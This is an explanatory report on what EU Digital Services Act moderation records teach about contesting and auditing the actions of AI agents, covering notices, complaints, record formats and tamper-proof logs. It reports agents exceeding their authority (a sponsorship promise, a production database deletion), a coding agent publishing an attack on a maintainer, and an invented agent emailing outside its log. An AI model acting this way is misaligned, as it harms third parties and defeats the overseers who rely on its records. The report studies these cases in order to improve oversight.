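# What records of automated platform decisions show about contesting the actions of AI agents

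## Platform decisions, AI agent actions and the records kept of them

Online platforms use software to decide what people may post, sell and earn money from. An automated moderation decision is one in which a program removes a video, hides a product listing or closes an account because the material seems illegal or against the platform's rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that makes online services explain moderation decisions, report on them and reconsider them on request. It also created a public record of them, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which showed 3.8 billion entries from 367 platforms for the 180 days up to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. Of these decisions, 43% were fully automated.

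An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a company's ordering system, to carry out a task in many steps without approval of each one. Agents can do things that other people will want to dispute, such as cancelling an order, refusing a refund or deleting a shared file, and the person affected may not know that software did it. Platforms have about three years' experience with a law that sets out what a person can demand after an automated decision goes against them, so their records are worth studying before writing similar rules for agents.

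### How a moderation decision runs

The final text of the DSA, from the Council of the European Union, defines content moderation as activities, "whether automated or not", that aim to detect, identify and address illegal content or content that conflicts with a provider's terms and conditions.

A platform first detects an item through its own software or a user's or organisation's report. The software may, for instance, match an image against a database of known illegal images or run a classifier, a model that sorts material into permitted and forbidden kinds. Article 16 requires every hosting service, meaning a service that stores information for its users, to let any person or organisation report illegal content electronically. The reporting form must have room for an explanation of why the item is illegal, its exact location, the reporter's name and email address (except for certain child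 sexual abuse offences) and a statement of good faith. The service must then confirm receipt, decide, and tell the reporter the outcome and how to contest it. It must also disclose any automation it used in handling the report.

Next the platform needs a ground for acting, which is either the law or its own terms and conditions. According to the European Commission, platforms based 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 on their terms, so the records mostly show companies applying rules they wrote themselves.

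A platform may restrict an item by removing it, disabling access to it, showing it to fewer people, labelling it or putting an age limit on it. It may also stop payments, suspend the service or close the account. A single decision can combine several of these restrictions.

Software can detect an item without deciding what happens to it. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical description of a database entry, has separate fields for automated detection (yes or no) and automated decision (fully, partially or not). If a customer reports a listing and a program deletes it without an employee, the entry should have "no" for detection and "fully" for decision.

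Then comes the notice. Article 17 obliges the hosting service to send the affected user a statement of reasons, at the latest from the date of the restriction. The statement has to cover:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances behind it, including whether it followed a report
- any use of automation in finding the item or deciding on it
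- the legal or contractual rule, with an explanation of why the item breaks it
- how to seek redress.

The information must reasonably allow the person to use those means of redress. The duty does not apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the person, the material is deceptive high-volume commercial content (roughly, spam), or an authority ordered the removal.

Under Article 20 of the DSA, users can complain about decisions made by an online platform, which is a hosting service that also spreads its users' material to the public. The platform must accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after it informs the person of the decision. Both a seller whose listing was removed and a customer whose report was rejected can complain. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Suitably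 qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a platform may not leave complaints to software alone. The DSA does not require this supervision for the original decision.

Article 21 also lets the user take the dispute to any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in highly complex cases. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and a platform that loses pays the body's charges. Both parties must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. Users may go to court at any stage. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, tells users that they can also complain to the national regulator under Article 53. It reports that many people still do not know they have any of these rights.

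A statutory right also does not guarantee a usable online form. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* reports that on 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to give Facebook and Instagram users easily accessible reporting and complaint systems. The Commission had raised its concerns in preliminary findings in October 2025. Meta now has four months to carry out the commitments.

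The duties depend on the type and size of the service. Articles 16 and 17 bind all hosting services. Articles 20 and 21 bind online platforms, but exempt micro and small enterprises unless they run a very large platform. A very large platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and faces yearly audits and fuller reporting duties. According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission supervises the very large services and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, while national authorities deal with the others. Peers adds that the courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA themselves. Some of this may change after an evaluation that the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* announced on 4 December 2026. The evaluation includes reporting, complaints and out-of-court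 disputes, and is planned to finish by November 2027.

### Four kinds of record

The Transparency Database comes from Article 24, which requires online platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the Commission for a public, machine-readable collection. Article 15 requires most online services to publish a yearly report on moderation, and Article 24 requires platforms to include in it the number and outcomes of out-of-court disputes, how often they carried out the rulings, and how many users they suspended for misuse. Under Article 42, very large platforms must publish these reports every six months and include the number and qualifications of their moderators and the accuracy of their automated tools, both broken down by language.

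Dispute bodies and AI companies supply two further kinds of record. The four count different things.

| Record | Who writes it | What it counts | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Database | The platform; the Commission hosts it | Statements of reasons, one for each decision | Almost in real time |
| Transparency report | The platform | Totals of decisions, reports, complaints and reversals | Yearly, or half-yearly for very large platforms |
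| Dispute body report | The out-of-court dispute body | Disputes that users brought to it | Yearly |
| Account ban figures | The AI company | Banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans | Half-yearly at Anthropic |

A database entry contains less than the user received. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it leaves out personal data, the options for redress and the moderated content itself. A researcher can therefore read that a platform removed a video under its hate speech rule, but cannot watch the video to check whether the rule applies. Entries also have no field for a complaint or its result, so users of the database cannot look up whether a particular decision was upheld on appeal. Entries stay searchable for 180 days and downloadable in daily files for 18 months. After that, the public has only aggregate statistics, which go back five years.

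Platforms cover appeals in their transparency reports, which must state how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. These are all aggregate figures, and until recently they were hard to compare because each company chose its own format. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* dates the first reports in a common EU format to February 2026. The new format uses the same content categories as the database, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) presents this as a way to check a platform's reports against its database entries. The two do not always agree. On 2 December 2026, officials and very large platforms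 discussed inconsistencies in how companies apply the two instruments, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

Dispute bodies are outside the platforms, which gives their reports a different value. Article 21 requires each body to tell its national regulator how many disputes it received, how they ended, how long they took and what difficulties it met. The European Commission counted just over 1,800 reviewed disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. That is few compared with the 165 million decisions users have appealed through the platforms' internal systems since the right took effect, 30% of which the platforms reversed. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues draw on the first of these reports, with data for 2025. They find early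 value in the system and list platform participation and information sharing among its limits. Some of them work for User Rights, itself a dispute body, so they have both inside knowledge and a stake in the findings.

Figures from AI companies are the most relevant to AI agents, though less relevant than they first appear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bans accounts that break its policies. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. For the previous six months, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. Reasons for a ban include repeated breaches of the usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported location. People must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form.

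The ban figures are moderation records like those of other platforms, although the company makes AI. They record decisions about people who use an AI system and do not cover what the system did to anyone else. A person without an account also cannot use an appeal process that requires logging in.

The DSA covers AI services only in part. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers some features of Claude.ai, leaves out the rest as outside the law's scope, and says that the EU's templates do not always suit such a service. The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026) reported on 31 August that the Commission had designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with extra obligations due by the end of December. The designation brings in audits and half-yearly reports, but it does not by itself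 give anyone a right to complain about what ChatGPT does, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms.

### Agents and the people around them

Three positions matter when an agent acts. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and can see its logs. The user is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task. An affected third party is someone who did not give the agent the task but whose interests its action affects.

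An invented example shows how they differ. A buyer at a company has told its AI purchasing agent to manage incoming orders. One is for 4,000 euros' worth of perishable goods from a small supplier. The agent misreads the delivery date, treats the goods as too late to use and cancels the order. The supplier learns of the cancellation six hours later.

Here the company is the operator, the buyer is the user and the supplier is the affected third party. If the company had rented the agent from a software firm that ran it and held the logs, the software firm would be the operator and the company would be the user. Either way, the supplier bears the loss and knows less than anyone else involved. To the supplier, it may look as if a customer changed its mind. The supplier has no indication that software made the decision, or that the decision was based on a wrong date that a phone call could have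 corrected.

Moderation mostly involves a simpler relationship. The person who loses a post or an account is a user of the platform, which normally has their contact details and a contract with them. Article 17 applies only where the service knows those details. The DSA goes beyond account holders in one respect, because people who report illegal content are also told the outcome and can contest it, but they must first notice the content and report it. The supplier in the example cannot report a cancellation it has not heard about, and none of the articles above cover the cancellation anyway, because cancelling a purchase is not content moderation.

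### Contestability and audit

Contestability is a person's ability to learn of a decision or action that affects them, challenge it, have it reviewed and obtain a remedy. The DSA provides for all four. The statement of reasons under Article 17 informs the person of the decision. Article 20 lets them complain to the platform, which must review the complaint under human supervision and reverse the decision if the complaint is justified. Article 21 lets them seek another review from someone outside the company.

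Each part depends on the ones before it. A company could staff an excellent complaints desk for its purchasing agent, but the supplier could not have used it for the first six hours because it did not know there was anything to complain about. Even a prompt and fair review may come too late. A platform can restore a video a month after removing it, but reinstating an order does little for the supplier once the goods have spoiled, so the remedy may have to be money.

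An audit is an independent examination of whether a system as a whole meets a set of requirements. Under Article 37, very large platforms must pay for one at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. To keep auditors independent, the law bars fees that depend on the result, excludes firms that sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and limits a firm to ten consecutive years. The auditors' opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive, the platform has one month to say how it will act on the recommendations or justify not doing so. The reports are made public, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), who built a search tool to get through them and the accompanying risk assessments, describe both in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* as legalistic, lengthy and often hard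 to understand.

An audit can start without a complaint and can cover decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose an auditor checked a sample of the purchasing agent's cancellations and found that the agent regularly misreads one date format. That finding would also apply to suppliers who never complained, including some who still believe their customer changed its mind. But it would not compensate our supplier for the 4,000 euros' worth of spoiled goods. A successful complaint would get the supplier its money, but the agent might keep misreading dates in everyone else's orders.

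## Deciding which agent actions can be challenged, and by whom

The DSA specifies which platform decisions people can challenge, but nobody has drawn up a similar list for AI agents. An agent might open 400 files, send six emails and cancel one order in an afternoon. If the operator sent a notice about every step, the recipient could easily miss the cancellation. Anyone drafting requirements for agents therefore has to choose which steps people should be able to challenge.

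### How far the comparison with platforms goes

A moderator who reviews a complaint can check one item against one rulebook, but an agent often works from a sentence or two of instructions. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on liability for harm done by agents, Yao (2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Someone reviewing the agent's promise would have no rule to apply and would have to work out what the request had authorised. Yao points out that a broad request can support either side.

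Platforms also act on their own systems, so they can usually restore a post they have removed. An agent changes things in other organisations' systems, where its operator may have no power to reverse the changes. The operator may also not know whom the agent has affected. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) includes among those affected the person who receives an agent's email, the audience for its posts and the holder of an account that it alters through another company's software. Finding and notifying all of them takes substantial engineering work.

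A sceptic could conclude that platform records are a poor guide to contesting agents' actions. Platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed internally, but those users had an account, a notice and a form, and the reviewers could see the post. The 30% rate doesn't predict how challenges would fare without those conditions. The sceptic can add that platforms mostly enforce terms they wrote themselves, so their users needed a special law to get a hearing. A supplier whose order is cancelled already has a contract, and can phone the customer or go to court whether a clerk or a program cancelled it.

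*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) takes the opposite view of the same history. Social media companies built services that worked, but still faced a crisis over who had given them the right to decide what people could say. Abiri expects AI companies to face the same crisis unless people can get reasons they understand and a credible review. But Abiri's examples are systems that have authority over many people at once because they rank speech, filter applicants or sort claims. A purchasing agent has no such authority and is only one side of a bargain. The comparison therefore fits agents that judge applications, claims and requests rather well, but it only loosely fits agents that trade or correspond for someone.

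For both kinds of agent, records need a field for complaints and their results, reviewers need to see the material, and people need to know what happened before they can complain. The argument from contract law also depends on people knowing what happened. A supplier can sue over a cancelled order, but it will argue its case badly if it does not know that a misread date caused the cancellation.

### What published descriptions of agents leave out

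Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, searched 63 public sources on agents for signs that developers had already solved these problems. The sources were 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They follow an action through seven stages, from the permission behind it to the route for contesting it. The table gives the question at each stage and the number of sources in which the matching feature was clearly or partly visible. At the permission stage, the feature is a stated limit on the agent's authority, and at the action stage it is a description of the agent's tools.

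| Stage | Question about a single action | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised it, and what did the authority cover? | 17 | 38 |
| Action | Which step changed something, and what did it change? | 40 | 15 |
| Trace | What evidence links the request to the effect, and who can see it? | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint | What pauses the agent before the change, and who can say no? | 6 | 40 |
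| Validation | Who or what checks the action, using what independent evidence? | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | What can someone undo, repair or compensate, and how soon? | 2 | 38 |
| Contestation | Who may challenge it, who reviews the challenge, and what remedy follows? | 1 | 28 |

In the Davos case, the permission covered a speaking slot or meetings, the action was the promise to pay, and the agent's messages could serve as the trace. The path broke at the checkpoint, because nobody had to approve the promise before the agent made it. Shi and DiFranzo care most about such breaks. A company may have good logs, an approval step and a complaint form, but the form won't help a complainant who cannot identify the action. In their own examples, the path breaks in different places. When a coding agent changes a shared repository, the record of edits is usually excellent but may not show why a colleague's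 file fell within the task. When an agent alters an airline booking, a second traveller who never used the agent may bear the consequences.

Contestability was clearly visible in only one source, a general work on designing AI that people can contest, and in none of the sources describing a working agent. To count, a source had to describe a route to review or remedy, and a feedback form alone was not enough. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 sources. Developers often recognise that an agent affects other people but describe no way for those people to object.

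These counts do not measure how many agents have a complaints process. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail, and most were research papers whose authors had little reason to describe such a process. One person coded the sources, and no second coder checked the judgements between "partly visible" and "unclear". Companies may also have controls they do not publish. Still, outsiders can usually find out what an agent is able to do, but rarely how to dispute what it did. This gap between the top and bottom of the table is harder to attribute to these limitations, because it appeared separately in the research papers and the other sources, and a word search of the texts also supported it.

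### Five questions for sorting actions

An operator can sort its agent's actions by type before deployment, and sort an individual action again if something goes wrong. Five questions are enough to do this in most cases.

1. Does the action change anything outside the agent's workspace? The workspace means the files and systems set aside for the task, where a mistake costs nobody but the user. Passing information to someone who did not have it counts as an outside change.
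2. Does it affect a third party? Third parties need a route of their own, because they cannot log in to the agent. Giving somebody lasting access to another person's data counts too, even before anyone uses the access.
3. How much is at stake for the person affected? The operator has to judge this from the other side. A 4,000-euro order may be a rounding error to the buyer and a month's profit to the supplier.
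4. Can anyone undo it, and until when? A cancellation may be easy to reverse at noon and pointless to reverse at six.
5. Did the agent use judgement? It did if it chose between options that no instruction or fixed rule had settled.

If an action changes nothing outside the workspace, the operator keeps a log entry for auditors but need not offer a way to challenge the action. If the action affects only the user, the user can complain to the operator as any customer would, with a proper review for serious or permanent losses. If it affects a third party, the operator should provide at least a correction contact, an address that reaches a person able to fix the mistake. Where the stakes are high or nobody can undo the action, the third party needs notice, reasons, human review and a remedy.

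If the agent applied a fixed rule, the reviewer checks the facts and whether the rule fitted them. If the agent used judgement, the reviewer has to be able to decide the matter afresh. The use of a fixed rule is no reason to refuse a challenge, since an agent can apply a good rule to a wrong date.

Most of these questions appear as risk factors in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It distinguishes agents that only read data from those that change it, and agents that follow a set procedure from those that use their own judgement. Companies use these factors to limit an agent and to decide when a person must approve an action beforehand, rather than to decide which actions can be challenged.

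In one of its case studies, Dayos, a software company, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It let its agent handle 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. The three criteria do not cover who would be harmed by a mistake. If the agent wrongly grants an access request, the employee who filed the ticket is satisfied, while the person whose records are now accessible has never seen it.

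Two studies help estimate whether this sorting would leave operators with too many actions to manage. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that tools that change things, rather than read or analyse them, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, and the category includes editing a file inside the workspace, so the share of outside changes is smaller. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single request from a model to a tool, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

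About 8,000 calls in the sample of a million were still classed as irreversible, and people might want to challenge other calls too. The sample leans towards long coding jobs with many small edits, and Anthropic's own model classified each call from what it could see of it. Even so, an operator can probably ignore most steps and concentrate on a small share of them.

### Six actions sorted

The table applies the questions to six actions. The answers are typical ones, and the details of a case can change them.

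| Action | Outside change? | Third party affected | Stakes | Possible to undo? | Judgement? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file in the task folder | No | None | Low | Nothing to undo | No | Log entry only |
| Emailing a customer a delivery date | Yes | The customer | Usually low | No, but a correction can follow | Little | Correction contact |
| Deleting a shared file | Yes | Colleagues who use it | Medium | While a backup exists | Sometimes | Correction contact; full route if the file is gone |
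| Cancelling a supplier's order | Yes | The supplier | Often high | For a limited time | Sometimes | Full route |
| Publishing a post about a named person | Yes | The person named | High | Not once others have copied it | Yes | Full route |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Yes | The applicant | High | Until someone else has the job | Yes | Full route |

Emails are hard to classify because they can do almost anything. A message giving a delivery date needs a contact for corrections, while one promising 24,000 francs needs the full route for challenges. Operators should classify emails by the commitments they make or the information they give, and treat "sends email" as a tool rather than a type of action. Reading can also change category when the agent shares what it read. If it opens a payroll file and repeats a colleague's salary in a report, the colleague can challenge that disclosure.

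The post about a named person comes from a real complaint in February 2026, when a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. According to Yao, the operator had reportedly given the agent wide freedom to find bugs, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. Because the maintainer had given the agent no task and had no account with its operator, a complaints system for users would not have helped.

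Job applicants should be able to challenge an agent's ranking even if the agent only ranks candidates and a manager sends the rejections. IMDA advises companies to track how often people overrule an agent, because a very low rate may mean that they approve whatever it proposes. If the manager has rejected the bottom half of every list for a year, the applicant's real dispute is with the ranking. Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, though it treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Human involvement is normal, so an operator that exempted every action involving a person would have little left to review.

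### What counts as one action

A person should be able to challenge a change an agent makes, together with everything that led to it. A task with 300 steps may then contain two actions open to challenge, or none. The reviewer can use the searches, drafts and files that led to the change as evidence, and nobody has to dispute them separately.

Research on where agents go wrong gives some support for counting changes instead of steps. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined agents on simulated airline and retail service tasks and separated steps that changed something from steps that did not. Each additional deviation in a step that changed something cut the odds of completing the task by up to 92% for airline tasks and 96% for retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success to about 24%. Deviations in the other steps had little or no effect.

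An agent that completes a test task may still harm other people, and a reading error can later lead to a wrong change. The purchasing agent misread a date, but it did no damage until it cancelled the order. The supplier would challenge the cancellation, and the reviewer would have to trace the steps back to the misread date. For disputes about authority, Yao suggests looking for the point at which the agent left the task it was given. In the Davos case, that point was the promise to pay, since Heyneman had asked the agent to contact people connected with the event.

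If an agent cancels an order, stops the payment and emails the supplier, the supplier should be able to challenge all three actions in one complaint. If an agent rejects 200 applicants with one faulty filter, each applicant's challenge should be decided separately, because some of them may have been unsuitable anyway. But the operator should link the 200 cases, so that if one challenge succeeds, it has to check the rest.

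A sequence of actions can also be harmful when no single action is objectionable, as when an agent harasses someone by sending forty payment reminders in a day. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the damage agents do when someone attacks them, reserves its top level for sequences of two or more completed actions of rising severity, such as copying data out and then deleting it. That definition would miss the forty reminders, since none is worse than the one before. A complaints process is safer if it lets people describe the harm and requires the operator to identify the actions that caused it.

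The operator is also the right place to send the complaint. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests that its business customers' agents send to its models, so it cannot reconstruct the task. It can do so for Claude Code, the coding agent it runs itself. If a supplier wrote to the model's maker about a cancelled order, the maker would often be unable to find the cancellation.

### Refusals and failures to act

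An agent that refuses a refund may change nothing in any system, so the question about the workspace would wrongly exempt the refusal from challenge. The DSA offers a useful precedent because it lets people complain when a platform rejects their report, even though the platform has left everything as it was. Similarly, an agent's refusal counts as an action if a person asked for a decision and the operator had given the agent the job of making it.

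Silence in response to a request is harder to deal with because it has no date. An operator can solve this by publishing a time limit for each kind of request, after which the person may treat the request as refused and ask for a review. Abiri calls for short, published timelines and adds that "silence should not default to denial". The time limit is consistent with this if missing it only entitles the person to a review, and the reviewer then decides the request on its merits.

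This leaves out things that nobody asked the agent to do. A supplier can challenge the rejection of a bid it submitted, but a supplier that the agent never found in a web search has no decision to contest. If the agent's searches consistently miss small firms, an audit is more likely than a challenge to reveal it.

A log of completed actions will not contain refusals, so the operator has to record them separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a control point between the agent and each of its tools. The control point can allow a proposed action, block it, or send it to a person for review, and it records every decision. Those records would include a refund that the agent proposed and the control point blocked, but not one that the agent never proposed, so the operator also has to log incoming requests.

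### Who may bring a challenge

Existing proposals tend to be designed mainly for the user. After a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, Replit's chief executive promised the affected user a refund, but only as goodwill. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a firmer system, in which providers register promises about what their agents will not do. The user receives a signed copy of each action and can file a challenge if they find a broken promise. Heyneman might have used such a system, but a supplier would need a different one, because suppliers receive no signed copies and do not know what the provider promised.

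The right to challenge an action should therefore depend on its effect. Anyone should be able to complain if the action affected their money, work, data, reputation or access to a service, whether or not they have an account. The maintainer could challenge the published attack, but readers who merely disliked the post could not. The user should keep a separate right to complain, because an agent can exceed its instructions in ways that harm the user. One action may lead to two complaints. Heyneman could object that he never authorised the sponsorship, and the organisers could object that they had relied on the promise.

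People should also be able to have a representative, such as a trade association or a union, bring a challenge for them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which looks at how people have contested AI systems in practice, finds that those directly affected usually start the challenge when the harm is tangible and the victims are identifiable. Other challenges concern an organisation's general conduct, such as weak human oversight or secrecy about its use of AI. Such a complaint may not concern a single action, so the operator should pass it to whoever audits the agent instead of rejecting it because it has no reference number.

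Nor should complainants have to prove that an agent was involved, since the operator can check that in its logs.

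## Keeping a record of actions that outsiders can check

An operator can check its logs to see whether an agent cancelled an order, but the supplier has to trust both the logs and the operator's account of them. Users of large online platforms similarly depend on the company's records, but an outsider can at least compare a platform's database entries with the totals in its transparency report.

### Two counts of the same decisions

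Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for the second half of 2025, the first period covered by the common report format. They collected all 630 million entries that eight social media platforms filed for that period. Nearly all concerned own-initiative actions, which a platform takes without a report from outside. The table shows how many of these actions each platform based on its terms of service.

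| Platform | Database (millions) | Report (millions) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | −0.068 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | +0.052 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | +0.089 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | +0.425 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | +3.299 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | +3.357 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 | +5.186 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 | 48.25 | −0.015 |
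| X | None | 20.87 | None |

The log-odds measure the gap as the natural logarithm of the number in the report divided by the number in the database. For users' content on YouTube, 29.95 million divided by 0.17 million is about 176, which has a natural logarithm of about 5.17. (The table has 5.186 because the researchers used unrounded counts.) Equal counts give 0, twice as many actions in the report as in the database gives +0.69, and half as many gives −0.69. X has no score because it filed no own-initiative entries, so the calculation would require dividing by zero.

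The log-odds measure a ratio, so they can make a large gap look small. TikTok scores only +0.425, but its report has almost 90 million more actions than the database, three times YouTube's shortfall. Late filing may explain some of this gap, but most of it remains unexplained. TikTok reported about 1.4 million actions a day and typically filed an entry 17.6 days after the decision, so it might have filed roughly 25 million of them after the end of December.

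YouTube was clearly able to file entries, since the counts for ads in its report and in the database differ by less than 2%. But more than 99% of the actions on users' content in its report are missing from the database. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms produce the two records through partly separate processes. X fits this explanation best. On the researchers' quality scale of 1 to 5, its database entries scored 1.00, the lowest of the eight platforms, while its report scored 4.67, the joint highest.

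Sometimes the database lists more actions than the platform's own transparency report. Snapchat's database entries include 1,755,538 actions that followed a report of illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA, but its transparency report lists 2,961. Snapchat may have counted ordinary in-app reports in the database and only formal legal notices in the transparency report, though the figures aren't enough to confirm this.

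The transparency reports contain only totals, so nobody outside YouTube can find out which actions are missing from the database. An operator of AI agents can avoid this problem by giving each consequential action one identifier when it happens. The identifier should appear in the action record, which is the stored account of the action, including who authorised it, its grounds and its effects. The same identifier should appear in any message to the affected person and in the complaint file. If the operator publishes totals, it should calculate them by counting the action records. An auditor who finds a mismatch can then ask for a list of the missing actions.

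### Late and missing entries

The DSA requires platforms to file entries "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the half-year and then worked through a backlog, with a median delay of 30.9 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days. Pinterest stopped filing for 16 days in October and caught up the following week. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the day of the decision and YouTube a day later, so prompt filing is possible even for a company with more than 50 million entries.

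Delays have been a problem since the database opened in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million entries from ten days that November. For content posted after the opening, entries arrived an average of 9.6 days after the decision.

A technical fault can also keep an entry out of the database without anyone noticing. In its guide, the European Commission warns platforms that an entry exists only if the database returns the code "201 Created". A platform that does not check for this code may wrongly believe it has filed an entry.

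Rules for agents should therefore set a filing deadline in minutes or hours. At TikTok's median delay, a record of the cancelled order would reach an outsider more than two weeks after the goods had spoiled. The operator should also keep a receipt for each record it files and resend any record that lacks one. Numbering actions consecutively also helps, because an outsider who receives actions 416 and 418 can ask for 417.

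*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), which proposes what a record of a decision must contain, gives another reason to write the record when the agent acts. It argues that readers cannot tell an explanation written later from a rationalisation, even if the explanation is accurate. An operator can enforce this timing by building the cancellation tool so that it cannot cancel anything until it has stored the agent's grounds. The tool can add the result afterwards.

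### What counts as automated

Facebook's and Instagram's counts match well, but their automation labels are hard to believe. Meta, which owns both platforms, reports heavy use of automated moderation, yet none of their 237 million entries is labeled "fully automated". X labels nearly all its entries as manual, but they show it deciding on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible without automation. Pinterest labels almost every decision in the database as partly automated, while its report describes very high levels of full automation.

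Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, had already found the problems at Meta and X in the database's first 100 days. Facebook reported automatically removing 46.7 million items from April to September 2023, or 94% of the total, but the database had no fully automated entries from Facebook. X labelled all 466,400 of its entries in the 100 days as manual. But its own report, which covered only 54 days, listed 2.05 million actions and attributed 74% of the actions against accounts to automation.

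TikTok's report and database entries now roughly agree on the share of removals that were automated, whereas in 2023 the report gave 45% and the entries gave 95%. Pinterest was the most consistent of the eight platforms in 2023 but had the largest gap between its automation figures in 2025.

Meta may have counted people who later check the software's accuracy as human involvement, as Trujillo and colleagues suggested in an earlier study. By that definition, almost nothing is fully automated, since most companies check their software at some point. The definition affects public statistics such as the European Commission's 43% figure for fully automated decisions. If Meta still files at its 2025 rate, relabelling all its entries as fully automated would add about six percentage points to that figure.

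For agents, the label should depend on something an auditor can observe. An action should count as fully automated if no person saw that particular action and had a chance to stop it before it took effect. If a buyer reviews a sample of cancellations every Friday, that review is useful, but a cancellation that took effect on Monday without anyone seeing it first is still fully automated. The operator's software should set the label from the approval step, so that nobody has to choose it. The record should also have separate fields for noticing the problem and choosing the response, as the database does.

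Other faults come from the design of the database. Kaushal and colleagues counted 33 fields about the decision in early 2024, of which only eight were always compulsory. The field for the content's language was optional, and in the 2023 data none of the eight social media platforms filled it in. The database also had no option for decisions about an account instead of a post, so platforms chose "other" and typed an explanation. In late 2025 more than three-quarters of Meta's entries were still labelled "other".

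A record format for agents should require every field that someone would need to challenge an action. Its list of action types should be based on what agents actually do, with a controlled way to add new ones. Otherwise, operators will file half their records under "other" too.

A program can check whether an operator has followed the format, and Trujillo and colleagues recommend such a check for transparency reports before publication. But a format check can miss defects. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, put one defect in each copy, and ran the copies through a standard format check. The check rejected every copy that lacked a compulsory field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the fields for the rule, the scope and the way to challenge the decision were blank. Stricter checks can detect blank fields, but no check limited to the record itself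 can detect a well-written falsehood.

### Why a tamper-proof log can be incomplete

Companies often present a tamper-proof log, usually built as a hash chain, as the solution to false records. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The operator can also sign the entries and regularly give an outsider the latest hash, which prevents the operator from secretly rebuilding the whole chain.

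None of this helps with an action that never entered the log. In an invented case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm states that a person approves every such email. The agent's log for March lists three emails with attachments, and all its signatures and hashes are valid. But the mail gateway, a separate system that every outgoing email must pass through, lists four from the agent's account. The log may have dropped one, the agent may have sent one by an unlogged route, or a person may have used the account.

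Better signatures would not close this gap, because a signature covers only the entries in the log. Suppose an agent sent three emails in March, all with approval, and logged them. If it had also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log, the signed log would be identical. Someone who reads only the log therefore can't tell whether a person approved every email.

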